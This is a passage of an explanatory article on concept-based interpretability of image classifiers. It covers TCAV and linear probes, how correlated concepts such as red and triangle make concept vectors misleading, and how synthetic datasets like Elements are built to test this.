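# Using Correlated Concepts in Synthetic Images to Tell What a Neural Network Represents from What It Uses

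## What it means to represent a concept and to use it

Concept-based interpretability explains trained neural networks in terms of properties people can name, such as colours, shapes and textures. A researcher may want to know whether the numbers inside a network carry information about such a property, and whether that information affects the network's answers. These questions are hard to separate using photographs, because properties tend to occur together in them (fire engines, for example, are mostly red). Some researchers therefore generate artificial images in which they control how often two properties occur together. They train networks on those images and compare the results of explanation methods with what they know about the images.

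Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained one such network in *Explaining Explainability*. Each of its images contains four objects, and the network outputs a score for every combination of two or three properties, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". The label "striped triangles" depends only on texture and shape, but the numbers inside the network must also carry information about red, because other classes need it. The network may or may not use that information when it scores striped triangles. If only triangles were red in the training images, for example, red would be a hint that a triangle is present. It might then raise the score for striped triangles slightly without changing any of the network's answers, so checking whether those answers are correct would not reveal the effect.

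### Concepts, activations and probes

In this field, a concept is a property that a person can name and label in an input, such as "red", "striped" or "triangle". A network consists of layers, and each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. The numbers that a layer produces for an image are that image's activations at that layer. If the layer has $m$ units, each image's activations are the coordinates of a point in an $m$-dimensional space.

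A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a concept from these activations while the network stays frozen. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that training a probe requires a rule that labels each input with the value of the concept and a simple model that learns to predict the label from the activations. The probe learns from images with and without the concept, which form the probe set. This set is distinct from the network's training data and may contain images the network was not trained on.

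Most probes are linear. They multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) records one argument for this choice, that a classifier has to make its classes linearly separable in its last layer anyway. A more practical argument is that a linear probe is too weak to solve a hard task by itself, so its success is evidence about the activations.

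### The concept activation vector

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) adapted the linear probe to explain classifications. Their method for a concept such as "striped" has four steps.

1. Collect a positive set of images that show stripes and a negative set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network as far as layer $l$ and record the activations $f_l(x)$ of each image $x$.
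3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two clouds of points. Its boundary is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a straight line.
4. Take the vector of length one that stands perpendicular to the boundary and points to the striped side.

The result, $v_C^l$, is the concept activation vector (CAV) for concept $C$ at layer $l$. The positive set can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from an image search to build a vector for "arms", a concept that turned out to matter for the class "dumbbell". Nicolson and colleagues report that the classifiers typically reach 80 to 95 percent accuracy, and their main experiments focused on vectors whose classifiers reached at least 90 percent on held-out images.

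### From a direction to a score

The CAV says where "more striped" lies in activation space. To find out whether moving that way matters to class $k$, let $h_{l,k}$ be the function that the rest of the network computes, from the activations at layer $l$ to the logit of class $k$ (the raw score, before the network converts scores into probabilities). The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ for image $x$ is the directional derivative

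$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l .$$

The sensitivity is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move along the CAV. With two units, a CAV of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a gradient of $(2, -1)$, the sensitivity is $1.2-0.8=0.4$, so a small step along the CAV raises the logit. For another image the gradient might be $(1,-1)$, which gives a sensitivity of $-0.2$, so the same step lowers the logit.

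Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) sums this up over $X_k$, the set of images of class $k$:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{\text{number of images in }X_k\text{ with positive sensitivity }S_{C,k,l}}{\text{number of all images in }X_k}.$$

A score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" means that the nudge raises the zebra logit for nine zebra images in ten.

Any two sets of images will yield a CAV, even two random ones, so the score needs a baseline. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many different random negative sets, typically 500, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. In one layer, this filter removed a high score for "dotted" on the class "zebra". Nicolson and colleagues instead compare each concept's CAVs with random ones. They train 30 CAVs per concept, each with the same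 positive images and a fresh random negative set, and train further CAVs to separate one random set from another. They accept a concept only if the mean scores of the two groups differ at $p<0.01$ in Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal variances. The mean score of the random vectors is often close to 0.5 but need not be, which is a reason to measure it. Passing the test shows that a vector behaves consistently and unlike a random one, but not that it carries only the concept on its label.

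The score records whether a concept's effect on each image is positive but discards the size of the effect. A concept with a tiny positive effect on every image therefore scores 1, the same as a concept with a large one. Kim and colleagues chose to count signs because a fraction is easy to read for a whole class, and they note that a different measure could use the magnitudes. If no non-linear step follows a layer, as can happen at the last layers, the gradient is the same for every image, so each CAV scores exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out.

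Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, found another problem with concepts that hardly matter. The sensitivities to these concepts are close to zero, so a little noise can flip the sign and with it the image's vote. More probe images make the CAV more stable but can leave the vote close to random. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that averaging over $s$ independent runs helps, because the variance falls as $1/s$. Schnoor and colleagues object that, with a fixed number of images, more runs mean fewer images and a noisier vector in each. They prefer to train one CAV on all the images and to replace the yes-or-no vote with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the sensitivity, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets how sharply it rises. A sensitivity near zero then counts as about one half.

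### Two definitions

A network **represents** a concept when a specified kind of decoder can read the concept from the network's activations. It **uses** a concept when changing that concept alone changes the network's output.

The definition specifies "a stated kind of decoder" because the result depends on which decoder is used. Sharkey and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures whether the activations depend on the concept in any way. By that standard, raw pixels represent everything visible in a picture. Such a probe can also score well by exploiting noise when the information is absent, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. A linear probe can miss information that is present in a form no weighted sum can extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore separates the presence of information from its linear decodability.

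Even a successful linear probe may have learned something other than the intended concept. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, gives the example of a probe for the target object's position. If a red mug was the only target in the probe's training data, the probe may simply report where the red mug is.

A network uses a concept if its output responds to the concept itself. The TCAV score is only indirect evidence of this, because a step along the CAV for red changes everything that vector encodes, which may include "triangle" if the two concepts occurred together in training. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses that researchers then check by intervening on the network or by other probing methods.

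### The four combinations

Representation and use can each be present or absent, and Huang and Chang found all four combinations inside one network in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025). They fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in synthetic images. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and keeps a vector, or token, for each patch, plus an extra "CLS" token from which it computes the final answer. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens. They also copied tokens between runs on images with different counts to see whether the predicted count changed accordingly.

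| Token and layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does copying the token change the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| CLS token, final layers | Yes, with above 90% accuracy already in the middle layers | Yes |
| Object tokens, final layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
| Object tokens, middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
| CLS token, early layers | Hardly | No |

Their tentative explanation is that in the middle layers, the network is still gathering traces of the count from many object tokens into the CLS token. In later layers, the object tokens hold the full count, but the network has stopped transferring it to the CLS token. The traces are imprecise. When an image of three objects was reduced to one object, copying in that object's middle-layer token from the full image changed the prediction from 1 to 2, but never to 3.

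These findings are about particular parts of a network and don't necessarily hold for the whole. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes three whole numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its hidden units compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and only the second unit feeds the output. A probe reads $k$ perfectly from the third unit, but overwriting that unit doesn't change the output. The network as a whole still uses $k$, because changing $k$ changes the sum. The network neither represents nor uses whether $i$ is larger than $j$, because the hidden layer keeps only the sum of those two numbers and swapping them doesn't change the output.

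Whether a network uses a concept also depends on the output in question. The striped-triangles network represents stripes and triangles and uses both for that class. It should also represent red without using it for that class, but it has to use red for "solid red squares". *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar case in a language model. The experiment split the model's activations into many simpler features and ranked them twice, by how much a probe relied on them and by how strongly they affected the model's true-or-false answer. Many of the features the probe relied on had little effect on the answer.

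A network can use a concept that a linear probe misses, even with only two units. Suppose each unit represents the colour of one object, with 1 for red and 0 for blue, and the class is "both objects have the same colour". Matching images land on the points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the others on $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. No straight line separates the two pairs, so a linear probe for "same colour" fails. The later layers can still compute whether the colours match with a non-linear step, and the output depends entirely on the result.

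Trained networks sometimes store information in non-linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols and a model trained on the board game Othello, though later work has qualified the Othello case. As of August 2025, nobody had shown that a pretrained large language model stores a variable non-linearly and that the variable affects its output.

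### Present, usable, used

Other fields have argued about the word "representation" for much longer. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, reviewed how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word, and doubt that even they themselves would all accept any single definition. They distinguish four aspects: an internal state carries information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a usable format, and the system may actually use it.

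The format of information doesn't determine whether it is useful. The signals that leave the retina contain the identity of the object in view, which is useful for many tasks, but the brain must process them much further before a simple decoder could extract that identity. A rat in a maze might represent the texture of the walls in an easily readable form even though the texture doesn't help it find food.

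The review builds three levels from these aspects. At the first, a state represents anything in the world that it depends on, so a heart rate represents excitement. The second requires information that the system could use, and the standard test is linear decoding. This test shows only potential use, because a state can pass it without affecting behaviour. The third requires a causal effect on later processing or behaviour. "Represent", tested with a linear probe, belongs to the second level, and "use" belongs to the third.

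Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels. An engineer who wants to retrain a network for a new task needs information in a usable format, whether or not the old task relied on it. At the second level, however, there is no way to decide which decoder is right, so a finding that a network represents a concept always depends on the researcher's choice of decoder.

Brains show the same gap between the second level and the third. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Behaviour alone can sometimes provide evidence of use. Baker and colleagues discuss experiments in which frogs hunted cardboard cut-outs that shared only a worm's general shape and movement. This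 suggests that the frogs rely on those features alone, unless they process such unnatural objects differently. Experiments with synthetic images depend on the same inference, so they carry the risk that the network processes synthetic images differently from natural ones.

### What the difference means for an audit

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, note that a medical model may encode a patient's race or sex, but that it is unclear how to establish whether the model uses this information. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding and use separately on 230,697 X-rays. They trained linear probes for 24 patient attributes on the final-layer activations of six frozen models. Then they subtracted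 the part of the activations that each attribute linearly predicts, and retrained a linear classifier for findings such as pneumonia on what remained. They measured performance by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Probes predicted sex at 0.942, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001. They predicted heart failure at only 0.774, yet removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. An auditor with only the probe results would have started with the wrong attribute. The near-zero drop for sex applies only to linear use, since a small non-linear network could still predict sex at 0.97 from the activations after removal. The drop for heart failure shows statistical dependence and may partly reflect other image features that accompany the disease. Removing the attributes that mattered (heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age) together lowered the AUROC by 0.026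 and did not make the classifier fairer, as the gaps between the sexes and between age groups did not narrow.

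## Why correlated concepts mislead explanations

If two concepts often occur together in the images, a TCAV score for one may include the effect of the other. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a model whose output depends only on whether an animal is black or white. Its data contain as many cats as dogs, but 90 percent of the cats are white and 90 percent of the dogs are black. The vectors for "cat" and for colour may then lie close together, so TCAV may link "cat" to the output even though species does not affect it.

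A concept can seem to matter because it occurs together with another that does matter, which is called confounding. Nicolson and colleagues call a concept's vector entangled when it also responds to a second concept. Their strict formal definition requires every image with the second concept to score higher along the vector than every image without it.

### Three places where correlation enters

An explanation depends on the training data, the probe set and the images researchers use to evaluate the result. Two concepts can be correlated in one of these image sets and independent in the others.

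Correlation in the training data affects how a network arranges features, but knowing that red and triangles went together in training is not enough to predict that arrangement. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that a model with too little capacity for all the features in its data may place a feature along directions that correlated features share, while capturing little of what is specific to that feature. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), by contrast, describes a case where correlated features did not share a direction. It compares models trained from different random starting points. With uncorrelated features, the angles between feature directions varied from run to run, but when features were correlated in pairs, the two members of each pair ended up at right angles.

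Correlation in the probe set affects the concept vector. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that different probe sets lead to very different explanations of the same model. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) used a skin-cancer classifier to isolate the effect of correlation. They inserted an artificial microscope lens into some of the images used to audit the network, but into none of its training images. Across nine sets of audit images, the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The network could not have learned to rely on the lens, so the lens's correct importance in the last layers was zero. But the linear probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation, reaching 12 percent of the total over 18 concepts and classes. Two scores based on concept vectors fluctuated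 but stayed high throughout.

Correlation between concepts in the evaluation images affects any average over those images, even if no probe is trained. Suppose a network gives every triangle a score of 1 and every other shape a score of 0. If all the red objects in the evaluation images are triangles, but only a quarter of the other objects are, the average score is 1 for red images and 0.25 for the rest, although colour has no effect on the score.

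Researchers often draw all three sets from one source, so the three correlations change together. Nicolson and colleagues built three versions of their synthetic dataset, Elements. In the first, every colour occurs equally often with every shape. In the second, only triangles are red, and in the third, red and triangle always occur together. The vectors for red and triangle became more similar from each version to the next, but that alone does not show whether the network or the probe set caused the change.

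### A worked example

A calculation can hold the network fixed and vary only the probe set. The following one is an original illustration, not a published result. Each image contains one object, in one of three colours (red, blue or green) and one of four shapes (triangle, square, circle or cross). The activation of an image is

$$a = r\,e_{\text{red}} + t\,e_{\text{triangle}},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a red object and 0 otherwise, $t$ is 1 for a triangle and 0 otherwise, and the two directions have length one and stand at right angles. The network's output is $t$, so it depends on triangle alone. All permitted pairs of colour and shape are equally likely. The red vector is the mean activation of red images minus the mean activation of random images, scaled to length one.

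Suppose only triangles can be red. Nine colour-shape pairs remain: the red triangle, and all four shapes in each of the other two colours. Every red image has the activation $(1, 1)$. Among random images, one in nine is red and three in nine are triangles, so their mean activation is $(1/9, 3/9)$. The difference is $(8/9, 6/9)$, and dividing it by its length, $10/9$, gives a red vector of $(0.8, 0.6)$. The network's output rises only along the triangle direction, so the directional derivative along the red vector is 0.6 for every image.

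| Permitted pairs | Mean of red images | Mean of random images | Red vector | Derivative | TCAV score for red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | (1, 1/4) | (1/3, 1/4) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 9: only triangles may be red | (1, 1) | (1/9, 1/3) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | 1 |
| 7: red and triangle always together | (1, 1) | (1/7, 1/7) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 1 |

With no correlation, the vector represents only red and the derivative is zero. When only triangles can be red, the TCAV score for red is 1, the maximum, although the network doesn't use red. When red and triangle always occur together, "red images" and "triangle images" are the same images, so the two concepts have the same vector and no score can distinguish them.

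The amount of triangle in the red vector follows a simple rule. For each unit of red, the vector contains

$$P(\text{triangle}\mid\text{red})-P(\text{triangle}\mid\text{not red})$$

units of triangle. When only triangles may be red, this is $1-1/4=3/4$, the ratio of 0.6 to 0.8. For the cats and dogs of Yeh and colleagues, the same rule gives $0.9-0.1=0.8$ units of white for each unit of cat. In this noise-free setting, even a small positive difference between the two probabilities yields a TCAV score of 1.

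A mixed vector also spoils attempts to remove a concept. A blue triangle has activation $(0, 1)$. Subtracting the part that lies along the red vector $(0.8, 0.6)$ leaves $(-0.48, 0.64)$, so the output falls from 1 to 0.64 although the image contained no red. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found such damage in text classifiers. They kept a concept's value constant in the training examples, so the classifiers did not learn to use it. Then they repeatedly trained a probe for the concept and projected the probe's direction out of the activations. On synthetic sentences, the classifiers' accuracy on their own task eventually fell to chance, and fell faster when the concept and the task were more strongly correlated. A researcher who took this drop in accuracy as evidence that the classifiers used the concept would have been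 wrong.

### What a different probe can fix

The error for red depends partly on how the researcher computes the vector. A hard-margin classifier separates two groups of points without errors and places its boundary so that the gap on either side is as wide as possible. Suppose only triangles may be red, and the negative images are all non-red but include some triangles. The positives lie at $(1, 1)$ and the negatives at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$. The nearest negative, the non-red triangle, differs from the positives only in colour, so the widest gap runs straight across the red direction. The classifier's vector is $(1, 0)$, pure red. (The usual random negatives would not work here, because some of them are red triangles and land on the same point as the positives.)

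If red and triangle always occur together, the classifier gets no examples of non-red triangles. All negatives lie at $(0, 0)$, and the widest gap between them and the positives runs along the diagonal, so the classifier's vector is $(0.71, 0.71)$. A pure red vector would also classify every image correctly, but its boundary would be only 0.5 from the nearest points, compared with 0.71 for the diagonal vector.

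Kumar and colleagues proved the general rule behind this result. They assumed that the concept's own feature is a single number that can classify every example correctly, and that the activations are centred on zero. Under these conditions, a maximum-margin probe uses other features if and only if those features separate the examples closest to the boundary of a classifier that uses the concept's own feature alone. The extra features widen the probe's margin but don't improve its accuracy. Because only the closest examples matter, a probe can pick up a second concept even when it is only weakly correlated with the first across the whole probe set.

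A simple average can also recover pure red if the researcher compares red triangles only with non-red triangles, since the difference of means is then $(1,1)-(0,1)=(1,0)$. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) similarly recommends drawing all the images for an average-based vector from one class, because otherwise the vector will point to a mixture of the confounding concept and the concepts that matter.

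If red and triangle always occur together in the images, no probe can separate them, because any rule that picks out one also picks out the other. Different images can solve the problem if the network keeps the two directions separate. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, note that fully correlated concepts cannot be separated without further assumptions, but that in theory a couple of examples with one concept and not the other can be enough. In the worked example, a few red squares or blue triangles would be enough.

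New images can't help a probe separate two concepts that training has merged inside the network. Suppose the activation is $(r+t)\,m$, where $r$ and $t$ indicate red and triangle, $m$ is the direction they share, and the output depends on the amount of $m$. A red square then produces the same output as a blue triangle, and no probe can find separate directions for the two concepts. But painting a square red changes the output, so the network does use red, and a high TCAV score for red is correct. The same score, from the same training images, can therefore be an artefact of the probe set or an accurate result about the network. To find out which, a researcher has to test the network on images that contain one concept without the other.

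### Accurate probes can still be mixtures

A mixed vector can still classify its concept perfectly, so accuracy doesn't reliably reveal the mixing. Along the red vector $(0.8, 0.6)$, a red triangle scores 1.4, a red square 0.8, a blue triangle 0.6 and a blue square 0. A threshold of 0.7 therefore separates red from non-red objects perfectly, even when all twelve pairs occur.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) makes the same point with two scores. One equals the target concept, and the other adds a fraction of a second concept, which Klein calls the nuisance. Both rank every positive example above every negative one and so reach an AUROC of 1, but only the second changes with the nuisance. To measure a probe's sensitivity to the nuisance, Klein edits the nuisance while leaving the target unchanged, then divides the resulting change in the probe's score by the average difference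 in score between examples with and without the target. A sensitivity of 0 means no net change, and 1 means that the edit moves the score as far as switching the target would.

Klein's simulation varies two of the sources of error separately. Each artificial activation has 256 dimensions and consists of a target direction, a nuisance direction, and noise. One setting controls how often the two concepts agree in the probe's training examples, where 0.5 means no correlation. The other controls the overlap between the two directions, measured by their cosine, which represents how the network has arranged the concepts.

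With no overlap, the nuisance sensitivity of every standard type of probe rose from about 0 to about 0.75 as the agreement went from 0.5 to 0.9. The rule from the worked example gives a similar figure for a noise-free difference of means, which at an agreement of 0.9 contains $0.9-0.1=0.8$ units of nuisance for each unit of target. Overlap also increased sensitivity when the training examples were uncorrelated, by 0.83 to 0.87 over the range of overlaps, while the AUROC of these probes changed by at most 0.03. Balancing the probe set therefore removes the sensitivity caused by correlation but not the sensitivity caused by overlap, which is hard to detect from AUROC. Klein does not present the simulation as a model of real networks, and its weak signal makes the effect of overlap larger than in some real data.

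Klein then tested probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in four settings. In restaurant reviews, the target was the writer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. In short biographies, the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. The other two settings used Amazon reviews, with negative sentiment as the target and either negation words or first-person wording as the nuisance. The table shows results for probes that were trained at an agreement of 0.9 and had an AUROC statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

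| Target and nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | Nuisance sensitivity, Qwen | Nuisance sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

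For some service probes, rewriting only a review's comments about the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite opinion. Ranking the probes by accuracy did not help find the better ones. Among competitive probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

The Amazon results suggest that the probe's training examples are the cause. Negation is naturally more common in negative reviews than in positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both. When Klein selected examples so that both nuisances were equally and strongly correlated with sentiment, the probes relied on first-person wording at least as much as on negation. With uncorrelated examples, the net effect nearly disappeared in the biographies and the Amazon reviews. Some of it remained for Qwen in the restaurant reviews, where the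 directions for service and food had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83. That overlap approximately predicted how strongly a difference-of-means vector responded to food.

Mueller and colleagues reached a more reassuring result with generated sentences. They varied how strongly two concepts, such as positive sentiment and the topic of science, were correlated in the probes' training data, and found that probes degraded only above a correlation of about 0.5. Klein's agreement of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.4, yet at that level the most accurate service probes for Qwen had nuisance sensitivities of 0.15 to 0.54. Both the data and the measures differ. Mueller and colleagues measured how closely a probe's score follows its own concept, and this measure can stay high even when the score also responds to another concept.

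A researcher who suspects a particular nuisance can select for probes that ignore it. Klein compared candidate probes on examples where target and nuisance disagree, and included candidates trained after projecting out the nuisance direction. For the service probes on Qwen, this lowered sensitivity to the nuisance from 0.69 to 0.34 and reduced AUROC by 0.007. For occupation, sensitivity fell from 0.22 to 0.03. The method needs labels for the nuisance, so it can't protect against one nobody has thought of. A language model made most of the edits and two language models checked them, so some edits may have changed more than intended. The experiments test what a probe's score responds to in a text, not what the language model does with it.

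### Concept vectors trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe could perform without any examples of its concept. They used ResNet50, a network trained on photographs, and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. Their procedure for "horse" had three steps.

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
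2. Run it on further images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a second probe that treats these 50 mistakes as the positive examples, and test it on real horses.

Averaged over all concepts, the second kind of probe was right 74 percent of the time, and ordinary probes were right 81 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often occur in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that accompany the concept. For instance, the vector for "car" also responded to roads and vegetation.

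The experiment shows that 74 percent accuracy is possible without any training image of the concept, so accuracy in that range is little evidence of what a vector represents. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much of an ordinary vector is wrong. The procedure selects images that already score high along the first vector, which itself makes the second vector similar to the first. The selected images may also share real features with the concept, as a cow shares legs and fur with a horse.

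A second test avoids this problem by keeping the objects in the evaluation images but replacing the backgrounds with random scenes that do not contain the concept. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83 to 55 percent, close to guessing, while that of vectors trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63 to 59 percent. Even these vectors did poorly, so the new images may be difficult for reasons other than the missing background. But the large drop for ordinary probes suggests that they relied heavily on the background.

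Ordinary probes became more accurate with more training images, but vectors computed as a difference of means did not. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that averaging is the reason. If a background feature appears in 99 of 100 positive images, the one exception barely moves the mean, whereas a classifier can shift its boundary to accommodate it. The worked example shows the same contrast, since non-red triangles in the negative set give the hard-margin classifier a pure red vector but leave a triangle component of 0.6 in the difference of means.

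## Building the images: concepts, classes and degrees of correlation

To test whether a network responds to red or to triangles, a researcher needs images such as red squares and blue triangles, and a program can draw as many as the test requires. Building the dataset takes six steps: choosing the concepts, choosing a renderer, defining the classes, setting the correlation, holding back images that break it, and checking what the finished data contain.

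### Choosing the concepts

The program must be able to draw each concept and vary it separately. In Elements, the synthetic dataset of Nicolson and colleagues, each image is 256 pixels in size and contains four objects. Every object has seven properties: colour, shape, texture, brightness, size, position and texture shift. Texture shift moves the pattern slightly, so spots do not always fall in the same place relative to the object's edge.

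The classes normally depend only on colour, shape and texture. The simple version of Elements has three colours (red, green and blue), four shapes (square, circle, triangle and plus) and three textures (solid, spots and stripes). The standard version adds yellow, cyan and magenta, and a fifth shape, the cross. In both, objects measure 48 to 80 pixels and their brightness ranges from 153 to 255, the maximum.

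Values of the same property exclude each other. An object can't be red and blue at once, so a program can't remove red without giving the object another colour. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, point out that changing one concept alone may be impossible when concepts are mutually exclusive. For properties with several values, they compare one value with another. For Elements, the question is therefore whether red matters compared with, for example, blue, and the researcher should choose the comparison in advance.

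It also helps to include concepts that do not affect the labels, because an explanation method that finds them important is wrong if the network has learned to ignore them. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, drew images with up to 15 shapes. Each shape appeared independently with probability 0.5, and only five of the 15 affected the labels. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses a dataset with 16 abstract patterns, four of which are irrelevant to every class. In both datasets, each concept is a separate item in the image. Elements, by contrast, gives every object a colour, a shape and a texture, so a researcher can correlate two concepts within one object.

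### Choosing a renderer

The simplest option is to use an existing dataset that contains every combination of a few properties. dSprites has three shapes in 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions, which makes 737,280 images. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) adds four colours, which brings the total to 2,949,120. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) builds the Trifeature dataset from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination.

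These collections show one object per image, which makes some tasks too easy. A network can then detect a striped triangle by checking separately for stripes and for a triangle. In Elements, a striped square may appear next to a solid triangle, so the network has to identify which object has the stripes.

The CLEVR dataset (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) also has several objects per image, with three to ten solid objects rendered in the 3D program Blender in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Nicolson and colleagues rejected it because each image takes about 4 seconds to generate, compared with 0.004 seconds for Elements. At those speeds, a training set of 70,000 images takes 78 hours with CLEVR and less than five minutes with Elements. Speed matters because every new degree of correlation requires a new training set.

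Another approach is to cut an object, such as a dog, out of one photograph and paste it onto a scene in another. The researcher controls how often the dog appears in each class of scene, but not what else the scenes contain. Nicolson and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell how each concept relates to the classes, or how similar the concepts are.

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) render artificial birds from five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Their program can draw the same bird with and without its beak. They kept the images simple because, when they tried real backgrounds and textured parts, networks learned to ignore these additions and the results hardly changed.

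| Dataset | What an image shows | Number of images or speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | One flat shape | 737,280 | One object, no colour |
| 3D Shapes | One solid object | 480,000 | One object |
| Trifeature | One flat shape with colour and texture | 100,000 | One object |
| Elements | Four flat shapes with colour and texture | 0.004 seconds each | Far from natural images |
| CLEVR | Three to ten solid objects | About 4 seconds each | Slow |
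| Pasted objects | A photographed object on a photographed scene | Depends on the photographs | Uncontrolled content in the scenes |
| FunnyBirds | A bird made of five parts | 50,500 | Only 50 of 2,592 possible birds |

### Defining the classes

Elements has a class for every combination of two or three concepts from different properties. The simple version has 12 pairs of colour and shape, 9 of colour and texture, and 12 of shape and texture, plus $3\times4\times3=36$ triples, for a total of 69 classes. The standard version has 153 classes, counted the same way.

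An image can belong to many classes at once. A single striped red triangle puts an image in four classes ("red triangles", "striped triangles", "striped red objects" and "striped red triangles"), so four objects can put it in up to 16. The network has to give a separate yes-or-no answer for each of the 69 classes.

This design is meant to force the network to represent every concept. The network needs colour to tell "red squares" from "blue squares" and shape to tell "red squares" from "red circles". Its last step computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so an accurate network must make the classes linearly separable in that layer. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the individual concepts must be linearly separable there too.

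That conclusion needs a further assumption, because no single class covers all red objects. An image contains something red exactly when it belongs to "red squares", "red circles", "red triangles" or "red pluses". A linear probe can detect red by adding up those four logits, but this works reliably only if each logit takes roughly one value when its class is present and another when it is absent. The argument also applies only to the layer just before the output, which Nicolson and colleagues leave out of their TCAV experiments. For earlier layers, a researcher has to use probes to check whether the network represents red.

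The guarantee also depends on high accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues trained their network until it was more than 99.99 percent accurate on the training images, and it reached 99.98 percent on validation images from the standard version.

The three variants of the simple version differ in which colours and shapes may occur together. Nicolson and colleagues report the total of 69 for the first variant, and the other counts in the table follow from the rules.

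| Variant | Permitted colour-shape pairs | Classes | Classes with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations equally likely | 12 | 69 | 69 |
| Only triangles may be red | 9 | 57 | 54 |
| Red and triangle only occur together | 7 | 49 | 43 |

If only triangles may be red, three pairs disappear ("red squares", "red circles" and "red pluses"), along with the nine triples that contain them. If triangles must also be red, "blue triangles" and "green triangles" disappear with their six triples. Some of the remaining classes always have the same answer as each other. For example, when only triangles may be red, every image with a striped red object also has a striped red triangle.

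Removing classes weakens the guarantee because it removes the tasks that require the network to tell the concepts apart. If only triangles may be red, no class requires the network to recognise the shape of a red object, so it can detect "red triangles" by colour alone. If red and triangle always occur together, a network that detects only one of the two can still get all 49 classes right.

### Setting the correlation

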